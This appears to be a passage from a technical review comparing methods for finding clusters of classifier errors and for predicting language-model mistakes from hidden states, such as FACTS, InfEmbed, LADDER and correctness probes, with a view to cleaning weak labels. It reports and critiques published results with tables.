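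If a classifier's features barely distinguish the groups, one can train another classifier whose features distinguish them more. FACTS, the method of Yenamandra and colleagues, does this with heavy weight decay, which keeps the network from learning much beyond the easiest rule, such as "grass means bird". They train networks with penalties of different strengths and keep the one whose probability for the correct answer varies most within each class. The method requires correct class labels but no subgroup labels.

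FACTS then fits a separate mixture of groups for each true class by maximising

$$\sum_i\log\Big[\sum_g\pi_g\,N_g(z_i)\,M_g(s_i)^{\alpha}\Big]$$

The first two factors are the same as in Domino, with CLIP's embedding as $z_i$. The new factor, $M_g$, is a bell-shaped distribution over $s_i$, the shortcut network's score for each class. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much weight these scores get.

The hardest test used NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. Yenamandra and colleagues built a task with six classes and six contexts, with pairings such as birds on grass and mammals on rock. Each context usually appeared with one class, so each class had five unusual contexts, and a search had to find all 30 unusual combinations. The table gives precision-at-10, and the percentages for NICO++ show how often a context appeared with its usual class.

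| Dataset | FACTS | Domino | Support vector machines (Jain and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

FACTS did only as well as Domino on Waterbirds and CelebA, where each class has at most one difficult subgroup. The support vector machines can average at most 0.2 on NICO++, because they return one group per class and each of the ten images scored in that group can count toward only one of five subgroups. Their scores therefore look worse than they are. Yenamandra and colleagues did not compare FACTS with GEORGE.

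They did test which part of FACTS produced the gain, using the 95 per cent version of NICO++:

| Information used in the mixture | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| CLIP embedding | 0.38 |
| CLIP embedding and the ordinary network's scores | 0.36 |
| Shortcut network's scores | 0.58 |
| CLIP embedding and the shortcut network's scores | 0.62 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the network that produced the scores, so comparing them gives direct evidence that strengthening the shortcut matters. The ordinary network's scores added nothing to CLIP, whereas the shortcut network's scores alone were more useful than CLIP. The groups' accuracy on the training images differed by 23 percentage points with the shortcut network and by 0.1 points with the ordinary one. The bound on accuracy gaps guarantees more separation between the groups when this difference is larger.

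The design of the task probably helped too. Yenamandra and colleagues observed that the shortcut network assigned images in an unusual context to the class usually found in that context. It would label an aeroplane on grass a bird and an aeroplane on rock a mammal. With six classes, the scores can therefore identify six contexts. The cow and camel example has only two classes, so the scores could show that a background looked typical of camels but not whether it was a beach or a desert.

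GEORGE used the same kind of regularisation on Waterbirds and CelebA. Its success on Waterbirds is therefore partly due to using a deliberately crude classifier, and is weaker evidence for searching the features of whatever classifier is available.

FACTS finds inputs on which a shortcut fails, whereas a user of weak labels wants to find the labels that are wrong. Yenamandra and colleagues show examples where the shortcut fails but the original classifier is still correct. In weak-to-strong training, the groups FACTS returned would be candidates to check against gold labels. A small supervisor might rely heavily on shortcuts, in which case its own scores could already be informative, but these experiments used only ResNet-50 image networks and did not vary their size.

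### Finding clusters of wrong labels

GEORGE, the support vector machines and FACTS all use the correct class of every example they search. Sohoni and colleagues also tested GEORGE after changing a fixed share of the training labels at random, and had it discard small clusters. As long as each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subgroup had members, GEORGE still improved on ordinary training, by about 3 points in worst-subgroup accuracy on the digits. With more wrong labels than that, real subgroups became hard to distinguish from groups of mislabeled examples.

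A weak supervisor with 70 per cent accuracy would usually far exceed this limit. Its mistakes are less scattered than random ones, though, and to use this, Sohoni and colleagues propose clustering the examples that share a label, then checking which clusters contain examples known to be correctly labelled. A cluster of mostly mislabelled examples should contain very few of these.

In the cow example, 500 images have the weak label "camel", and 25 of these are cows on sand. Suppose the embedding puts those cows in their own cluster. If their labels were right, gold labels for a random 300 of the 1,000 images would include seven or eight camels from that cluster. Finding none would be strong evidence that the whole cluster was mislabelled. The test would not work with the supervisor's own features, because they place the cows on sand exactly where the camels are. Sohoni and colleagues did not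 try the proposal, so how well it works with any embedding is unknown.

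## Comparisons of complete methods and a study with human users

Slice discovery papers usually compare complete methods, so either the embedding or the clustering could explain a better score. InfEmbed, the method introduced in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, differs from competing methods in both. It takes its embedding from inside the classifier, but not from the last hidden layer, and groups two errors when the same training data helped cause both.

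### Grouping errors by their causes

InfEmbed starts from the gradient of the loss on each example. The gradient lists, for every weight in the classifier, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes. An influence function combines two gradients to estimate how the loss on test example $i$ would change if someone removed training example $t$ and trained the classifier again:

$$I(t,i)=\nabla L_t^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L_i$$

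Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The influences of all training examples on $i$ form a list as long as the training set. Two errors count as having the same cause if their lists are similar.

These lists are too long to cluster comfortably, and $H$ is too large to invert. InfEmbed therefore replaces $H^{-1}$ with an approximation, $M\Lambda^{-1}M^{\top}$, that keeps 100 directions in the space of weights. Each example then gets an influence embedding of 100 numbers:

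$$\mu_i=\Lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}\nabla L_i$$

The dot product $\mu_t\cdot\mu_i$ equals the approximate influence of $t$ on $i$. The squared distance between two examples' lists of influences is at most a constant times the squared distance between their embeddings, so examples with nearby embeddings have similar lists. InfEmbed forms the groups by running k-means on the embeddings.

The link to a classifier's own features is clearest when only the weights of a linear last layer count. Leaving the Hessian aside, the similarity of two gradients is then

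$$\nabla L_i\cdot\nabla L_j=\big[(y_i-p_i)\cdot(y_j-p_j)\big]\,\big[z_i\cdot z_j\big]$$

where $z$ is the example's last-layer embedding, $y$ is its correct label (1 for the true class and 0 for the others) and $p$ lists the predicted probabilities. The second bracket measures how similar the features are, and the first measures how similar the errors are.

A weak supervisor that looks only at backgrounds might label every animal on sand a camel with 95 per cent confidence. A cow and a camel on sand would then have the same features, so the second bracket could not separate them. But $y-p$ is $(0.95,-0.95)$ for the cow and $(-0.05,0.05)$ for the camel. The first bracket is therefore 1.8 for two cows on sand and about −0.1 for a cow and a camel, so k-means can easily put the cows in their own group.

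This works only because the gradient contains the correct label. If a user had no gold labels and used the weak label "camel" instead, $y-p$ would be $(-0.05,0.05)$ for both animals and their embeddings would coincide again. Influence embeddings can therefore help describe a supervisor's errors when gold labels are available, but they cannot flag errors among inputs that have only a weak label.

### InfEmbed on the two benchmarks

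The table compares InfEmbed with Domino on the settings in Domino's benchmark that use trained classifiers. Each cell gives precision-at-10, first for Domino with encoders trained on text and then for InfEmbed.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| X-rays | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

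InfEmbed gained most on rare slices in photographs and X-rays. Searches of the classifier's last-layer features had done badly on these slices, so a classifier may contain more usable information about them than those searches suggested. The paper also reports that InfEmbed's groups were more coherent, but the comparison favours InfEmbed because it measures coherence by the quantity that InfEmbed's k-means step minimises.

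On SpotCheck, the benchmark of drawn shapes, InfEmbed had a discovery rate of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for PlaneSpot, the next best. Its false discovery rate was 0.15, about twice that of PlaneSpot and Domino. This is weak evidence for a better embedding. InfEmbed's paper varied only four features, whereas Plumb and colleagues varied six to eight, yet its figures for Spotlight and Domino match theirs exactly, so the methods were probably not all tested on the same images. InfEmbed's lead over PlaneSpot is also smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.09 in its discovery rate.

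The clustering algorithm seems to have made little difference on the shapes. The discovery rate was 0.92 with DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, and 0.89 with spectral clustering, which works on a graph of similarities. This suggests that the embedding itself separates the slices well, helped by the correct labels it contains.

InfEmbed also worked on a language model, BERT, which classified news articles into four topics and made 475 errors on 7,600 articles. Nine of the 25 groups had an accuracy of at most 10 per cent, and together they contained about 438 of the errors. One consisted of 45 business articles that BERT had all classified as "world", perhaps because they named countries. However, with four topics, there are only 12 ways to mistake one topic for another. In another group, 94 per cent of the articles were labelled "science and technology" and BERT predicted "business" for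 93 per cent, so a table of labels against predictions would have found much the same group. Many of those articles were about technology companies, and their labels in the dataset may have been wrong.

One group of photographs shows more clearly what influence can add. An ImageNet classifier often misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks, and InfEmbed put these errors in one group. The images that most harmed the predictions all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. An encoder that arranges images by their main object would probably separate snakes from clocks.

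Tracing errors to training data requires access to that data and to the classifier's gradients. The InfEmbed paper tested this approach by adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group. The classifier then failed on unmarked X-rays from that group, and about 80 per cent of the most harmful training images carried the mark. But every training image from that age group carried the mark, so this figure can't separate the mark's influence from that of the age group.

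### One embedding, four ways of searching it

InfEmbed's lead over Domino would be better evidence for its embedding if clustering made little difference. Yu and colleagues show that it makes a large one. They ran four methods on the public photograph settings of Domino's benchmark, all with the same version of CLIP, and measured precision-at-10:

| Method, all with CLIP | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
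|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |

With the embedding fixed, the best method beat the worst by 21 to 43 percentage points, while changing the embedding in Domino's own experiments on photographs made a difference of nearly 15 points. Manifold compactness, the method of Yu and colleagues, beat Domino by 9 to 11 points without using any information from inside the classifier. InfEmbed's gains over Domino on correlation and noisy-label slices in photographs were no larger than those of manifold compactness. InfEmbed gained 25 points on rare slices, but Domino's score there was 12 points lower in the InfEmbed paper than in Yu and colleagues' experiments, which used fewer settings.

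PlaneSpot beat Domino on drawn shapes when it used the classifier's own features, but it came last here with CLIP. The benchmarks also differ, so the change of embedding may not fully explain the result. A search procedure that suits one embedding may work poorly with another, so a fair comparison of embeddings would need several procedures.

### One method with three encoders

Manifold compactness measures how closely a group hangs together. Yu and colleagues link each example to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The compactness of a group $S$ is

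$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is among the ten nearest neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. A score of 8 means that, on average, eight of a member's ten nearest neighbours are also in the group. The method gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the classifier's loss on example $i$. A cap on the sum of the weights limits the size of the group. The first term favours errors, the second favours neighbours, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

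Giving some weight to neighbours also helps find new errors. Yu and colleagues train a small network to recognise the group from its embeddings, then use it to pick out test images of the same true class. For blond people in CelebA, the classifier was right on 27.8 per cent of the images picked when $\lambda$ was 0, but only 18.1 per cent when it was 0.8. Errors that lie close together seem easier to recognise elsewhere than errors chosen only for their high loss.

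The table gives the full results for the three outside encoders that Yu and colleagues tried on CelebA. Accuracy is the classifier's accuracy within the group, so lower is better.

| Encoder | Blond, accuracy | Blond, compactness | Not blond, accuracy | Not blond, compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 33.8% | 8.09 | 75.7% | 5.54 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 8.77 | 71.7% | 5.38 |
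| ImageNet labels, ResNet-50 | 32.8% | 7.22 | 67.0% | 4.75 |
| Whole class | 76.4% | – | 98.2% | – |

None of the encoders was clearly the best. A group of blond people contained about 150 portraits, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 4 points. The largest difference between encoders, 8.7 points among people who aren't blond, is less than twice its standard error. Differences in compactness are harder to interpret, because the score depends on the space used to count neighbours.

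Similar scores do not mean that the encoders found the same people. The validation set held 3,056 blond people, and the classifier was wrong on about 720 of them if it was as accurate there as on the test set. A group of 150 with 33 per cent accuracy contains about 100 errors, so three groups could have these scores without sharing any portraits. The sample that Yu and colleagues print from the first encoder's group shows only men. They also print five portraits from each of the other two groups to show that these are coherent, but five are too few to show how much the groups overlap. A user could count the shared members to find out whether a second encoder adds anything.

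These encoders date from 2021 or earlier. Newer ones such as DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, may arrange portraits differently.

Yu and colleagues also looked for errors made by a BERT classifier of toxic comments. They used the embedding from a pretrained BERT of the same size, so it was close to the classifier's own features before it learned the task. The classifier recognised 61.2 per cent of toxic comments overall but only 25.2 per cent in the group found by manifold compactness. Most comments in that group were positive about minorities, and the classifier seems to have treated this as a sign that they weren't toxic. A pretrained language model's embedding can therefore be enough to find a coherent group of errors. Domino did much worse with the same embedding, finding a group with 56.1 per cent accuracy.

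### Translating own features into CLIP's space

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) combines a classifier's own features with those of an outside encoder, CLIP. It fits a function that predicts CLIP's embedding of an image from the classifier's features for that image. Then, for each true class, it subtracts the average predicted embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. The difference should point towards whatever the classifier relies on to get the class right.

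Because CLIP embeds text in the same space, LADDER can search for the sentences that best match this difference. For photographs, it gives GPT-4o 200 sentences from automatically written captions, and GPT-4o proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. In Waterbirds, the sentences for waterbirds mentioned oceans, docks and boats. The classifier correctly classified 97 per cent of waterbirds with docks and boats and 68.8 per cent of those without. On chest X-rays, LADDER found that the classifier recognised a collapsed lung in 97.7 per cent of patients who had a chest tube, the treatment for it, and in 48.1 per cent of patients who had a collapsed lung but no tube.

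The translation step connects the classifier's own features to words. Ghosh and colleagues also argue that it preserves what the classifier represents, whereas Domino and FACTS embed the images directly with CLIP and do not use the classifier's features. In their comparison, LADDER did about as well as both on photographs. On medical images, where LADDER used versions of CLIP trained on X-rays or mammograms, its precision-at-10 was 0.9 compared with 0.6 on chest X-rays, and 0.6 compared with 0.4 on mammograms.

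LADDER also uses a language model and a collection of captions or medical reports, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the translation. Running LADDER with CLIP's actual embeddings in place of the predicted ones would isolate it.

Translation cannot restore a distinction that the classifier's features have lost, so the cow and the camel on sand would still map to the same point. If most animals on sand in the images used to fit the translation were camels, it would place a cow on sand near CLIP's embedding of a camel, and the matching sentences would wrongly describe a camel.

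LADDER's score for an attribute requires no correct label, so a user could compute it for every weakly labelled input, but it would not necessarily flag the errors. Most healthy people, like the missed cases, have no chest tube, so the absence of a tube would hardly separate the missed cases from the other patients whom the classifier calls healthy.

### What people concluded from the groups

A description is useful only if the classifier does badly on the inputs it covers. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could write such descriptions from the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot return. Domino used CLIP's features, and PlaneSpot used the classifier's own.

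The classifier was a ResNet-18 that recognised objects in COCO photographs. Johnson and colleagues did not plant any slices, so all its errors had arisen naturally. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four groups from each method and, for comparison, made four groups of randomly chosen misclassified images.

Fifteen computer science students each reviewed 12 groups of images without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, a student saw 20 images with the errors marked, described the kind of image the classifier seemed to fail on, and selected the images that matched the description. Three students reviewed each group, producing 180 descriptions in total.

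To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find the images of the object that best matched it, then kept up to 40 that fitted on inspection. They called the description correct if the classifier's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 images that best matched the object's name. They could find at least 15 fitting images for 136 of the descriptions. They also tried two other ways of checking:

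| Check | Random errors | PlaneSpot, own features | Domino, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | 35% correct | 49% correct | 73% correct |
| Compared with all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| As above, with images that match the description better than the object's name | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant in every check. Its advantage over PlaneSpot was 24 points in the main check, with a p-value of 0.059 after correction for multiple comparisons. The p-value was 0.47 in the second check and 0.032 in the third. These tests may overstate the certainty, because each method had only 20 groups and three students described each group.

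The study is still some of the best evidence on naturally occurring errors. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino on COCO photographs with planted slices, but Domino did better on natural errors. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, but the reversal would be expected if training on wrong labels had made the planted slices stand out in the classifier's own features. The researchers' interests are unlikely to explain Domino's success, since all four had helped develop PlaneSpot.

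However, using CLIP in the check may have favored Domino. Domino looks for errors that lie close together in CLIP's space, and the check retrieved images close to the description in the same space, so it could have retrieved images from the region where Domino had found the errors. The images also came from the set that the methods had searched, so some may have been in the groups themselves. Domino and PlaneSpot also cluster and rank their groups differently, so the 24 points can't be attributed to the embedding.

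The students found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot about equally coherent. On average, their descriptions fitted 12.9 of the 20 images in a Domino group and 12.8 in a PlaneSpot group, compared with 8.8 in a group of random errors. But the number of images a description fitted was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. An embedding that produces coherent, easily described groups may therefore still lead its user to a false conclusion.

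The three students also often disagreed, giving equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups and three different ones for 30 per cent. Anyone using a description to discard weak labels would need to test it first. If it covers 5 per cent of the inputs, about 15 of 300 gold-labelled inputs will fit it. If the supervisor is right on half of these, the standard error of its accuracy is 13 points, too large to confirm a 20-point gap. Buying 60 new gold labels for inputs that fit the description would reduce the standard error to about 6 points.

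## Predicting a language model's errors from its own or another model's hidden states

Most weak supervisors of interest are language models, but nearly all the comparisons of embedding spaces used image classifiers. The closest evidence from language models comes from studies that try to predict from hidden states whether an answer is wrong. Several of these compare the answering model's own hidden states with those of another model that processes the same text.

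### How a correctness probe works

A correctness probe, like Uzunoğlu and colleagues' network for chess puzzles, is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether a model's answer is right. To train one, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and save the hidden state from one layer at one position in the text. They fit the probe to predict the marks from the hidden states, then test it on other questions. The usual measure is again the AUC, also written AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

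Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest probes. They average the hidden states $h$ for questions that the model answered correctly and for those it answered wrongly, then measure how far a new state lies along the line between the two averages:

$$s(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}\rVert}$$

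Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. This probe worked well on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it matched one trained on 48,540. A user with 300 gold labels could therefore train this kind of probe.

A high AUC shows that the hidden states contain information about errors, but clustering might still miss it, because the probe learns which direction matters from examples already marked as correct or incorrect. The probe also puts every error on a single scale, so mistakes with unrelated causes can get the same score. A low AUC does not prove that the information is missing, since a non-linear probe may find what a linear one misses. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a non-linear one when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length before answering and the probes used its hidden states from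 before the reasoning.

### The case for a model's own states

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed the hidden state at the words that make a response right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The table compares this probe with one at the end of the question and with a measure of confidence, the model's lowest score for any part of the exact answer. WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

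| Signal (AUC) | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, WinoBias | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Confidence in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The hidden state at the end of the question can show only that the model is likely to fail. The hidden state at the answer also depends on which answer the model gave. When a weak supervisor's label is a single word, the supervisor's hidden state at that word is the natural choice.

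The probe's advantage over confidence was largest on WinoBias. This may be the same effect that made an image classifier's own features more useful on correlation slices, since a probe could learn to recognise sentences where the stereotype points to the wrong answer.

These models had not been fine-tuned on the tasks, so their confidence was probably less well calibrated than that of a supervisor trained on correct labels. Hidden states can add much less when the user combines several output signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to such a combination raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, where correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The identifier alone already gave an AUC of 0.98 for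 Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

Orgad and colleagues also tested which kinds of mistake the hidden states reveal. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise patterns across those answers from the hidden states of a single response. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.90 across four models for questions where a model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A model's own states therefore reveal guessing much better than they reveal consistent mistakes, and a supervisor's systematic errors are more like consistent mistakes.

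A probe can still detect some consistent mistakes, however. On some questions, the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. When Orgad and colleagues used a correctness probe to choose among the model's 30 answers to each of these questions, accuracy rose substantially.

### Transfer between tasks

A user may have gold labels for one task and weak labels for another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but few did better than confidence alone. Those that did were mainly trained and tested on tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

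Later results are mixed. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found poor transfer even between similar question-answering tasks. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on simple sums detected errors in the steps of GSM8K school maths problems with up to 85 per cent accuracy. The sums and the steps both require arithmetic, so this result agrees with Orgad and colleagues' finding about similar skills.

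Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared transfer from a model's own states with transfer from an outside encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They trained both on TriviaQA, using six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and only the text of the question. On further TriviaQA questions, the outside encoder did slightly better. On three other sets of factual questions, the models' own states did better than every alternative, including the encoder and the models' stated confidence:

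- by 5 to 18 points of AUC on which country a city is in
- by 10 to 22 points on the birth years of notable people
- by 4 to 15 points on Olympic medals

Neither worked well on GSM8K.

An outside encoder may pick up topics that are difficult in TriviaQA but need not be difficult elsewhere. However, the comparison also changed the type of probe, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a difference-of-means probe on the models' own states but logistic regression or decision trees on the encoder's embeddings. The simpler probe may transfer better whichever embedding it uses. Taking some gold labels from the inputs that the supervisor will label would avoid much of this transfer problem.

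### Predicting failure from the question alone

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between a model's own hidden states and those of other models as predictors of its errors. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. They gave each model the questions without any answers, then trained linear probes on its hidden states to predict whether a target model would answer correctly.

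On the complete test sets, the target's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would answer correctly would therefore also be right for Llama about 80 per cent of the time, even if it used no information specific to Llama.

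They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A probe that only predicted Gemma's success would be wrong about Llama on every one of these questions. The table gives the AUC from the target's own states minus the best AUC from another language model's states, averaged over layers. These results come from a version of the experiment that also included the larger Qwen-3-32B.

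| Target | Mintaka, all | TriviaQA, all | HotpotQA, all | Mintaka, disagreement | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 |

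The positive values under disagreement are evidence of what Ashuach and colleagues call privileged knowledge, information about a model's own correctness that other models' states lack. The advantage appeared at about the tenth to fifteenth layer and grew with depth, which would fit a signal that arises when the model retrieves facts. They found no such advantage in maths.

These differences hardly matter for flagging errors, which a user has to do across all the inputs. There, the best hidden states from another model were between 0.021 worse and 0.014 better than the target's own on factual questions. Model size also made little difference. Hidden states from models less than a third the size of Qwen-3-32B predicted its failures slightly better than its own did.

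A likely reason is that probes at this stage mostly detect hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, once the baseline included question difficulty, a model's states early in its reasoning added little when comparing different questions. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A weak supervisor gives only one label to each input, so the user needs predictions across questions.

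### Judging an answer with a stronger model

Another model can process the question together with the supervisor's label. If that model can answer the question itself, it may detect a wrong label without any information about the supervisor.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by fine-tuning language models to judge answers. They used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, to train each judge on about 10,000 marked answers. Their main test used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

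| Model that answered | Judge | AUC, question only | AUC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

With the question alone, Qwen and Llama predicted Llama's success about equally well. With the answer included, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, and also better at judging its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of the subject. Qwen answered 83.5 per cent of the MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3 per cent.

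Xiao and colleagues also report accuracy, but it is not very informative in the question-only test. Llama and Qwen were 77.6 and 78.2 per cent accurate at predicting whether Llama would be right, and always predicting success would have scored about the same.

To see what the AUCs could mean for weak labels, suppose that 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, that a judge's scores for right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, and that a user drops the 30 per cent of labels with the lowest scores. At an AUC of 0.788, about 58 per cent of the dropped labels and 18 per cent of the kept labels would be wrong. At 0.875, about 69 per cent of the dropped labels and 13 per cent of the kept labels would be wrong.

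The experiment closest to weak-to-strong training used three sizes of the same model family. Gemma3-4B judged its own answers with 68.7 per cent accuracy, while the 12-billion-parameter version judged them with 81.7 per cent accuracy and the 27-billion-parameter version with 83.1 per cent. Gemma3-4B judged the largest model's answers with 79.4 per cent accuracy, but 78.8 per cent of those answers were right, so calling every answer right would have been almost as accurate. A stronger model from the same family can therefore judge a weak model's answers far better than the weak model can, even though the two probably share much of their training data.

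Training on other models' mistakes helped too. Xiao and colleagues trained one judge on answers from eight models, then tested it on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen. Its AUC was 0.876, versus 0.853 for a judge trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. The judge trained on eight models' MMLU answers ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a judge trained on that dataset, although its probabilities on TriviaQA were poorly calibrated. It transferred better than the probes Orgad and colleagues tested, perhaps because a judge that can recognise a correct answer depends less on patterns in one model's errors.

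However, these experiments measure what a model can learn to judge after fine-tuning, not what its existing embedding contains. A probe trained on the strong student's unchanged states with 300 gold labels may not match a fine-tuned judge's AUC of 0.875. Xiao and colleagues found that stronger models tended to be better judges even without training, but they asked the models for a verdict rather than probing their states.

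Studies disagree on whether models have privileged access when explaining or predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for a model trained on its own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of themselves were more useful than explanations from other models.

#### Hidden states from an outside observer

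Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of observer models, which they left unchanged. One model wrote answers, an observer processed the finished text, and the classifier had to find the exact point where each false passage began. Such points made up 2.4 per cent of the text written by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score 0.024 on this text.

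The hidden states of Gemma 2 2B gave a score of 0.471 on SmolLM2's text, compared with 0.362 for SmolLM2's own states. The choice of layers may explain part of this gap. With the simplest classifier, Gemma's states gave an F1 score of 0.48 and SmolLM2's gave 0.35, but SmolLM2's score rose to 0.44 when Gupta and Buscaldi used ten randomly chosen layers instead of the ones they had selected. They did not test random layers for Gemma.

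They also tested SmolLM2 as an observer of Mistral-7B, a model four times its size. SmolLM2's states gave the better score with three of the five classifiers, and Mistral's own states did with the other two. The best scores were 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's. This test had only 57 starting points and a single training run, so it cannot show which states are better. It suggests that an observer can be useful without being stronger than the model it observes.

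### Slice discovery on text

A probe or judge can flag a weak label as doubtful, but it doesn't show what kind of input the supervisor mislabels. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin et al., 2022) presents a slice discovery benchmark for text classifiers. It covers nine datasets, including grammatical judgements, film reviews and toxic comments, and three types of classifier (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA).

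Their method, Edisa, is a variant of Domino that uses the classifier's own representation of each text. It replaces the correct label $y$ with the difference $y-p$ between that label and the predicted probabilities $p$. Edisa learns its groups from labelled examples and then assigns unlabelled ones by adding up the possibilities for the missing label:

$$P(g\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_g\,N_g(z)^{\gamma}\,M_g(p)^{\lambda_p}\sum_{y}D_g(y-p)^{\lambda_E}$$

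The distributions $N_g$, $M_g$ and $D_g$ describe the embeddings, predicted probabilities and differences typical of group $g$, and the exponents set their weights. Edisa flags an input that falls into a group with many errors, so the same groups can be used for both description and flagging.

The table gives the share of flagged inputs that the classifier got wrong, averaged over the nine datasets. The confidence column gives this share when the flagged inputs are those with the least confident predictions, with the same number flagged as by Edisa.

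| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Lowest confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

Confidence alone gave most of the gain over random flagging. Hua and colleagues tested what the embedding added by removing it from Edisa. On a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, the share of flagged examples that were real errors fell only from 60.1 to 58.0 per cent. On the grammar dataset it fell from 63.2 to 46.6 per cent, but the complete method had flagged only 38 sentences there. A small contribution from the embedding is expected under the calibration argument when classifiers are tested on data like their training data.

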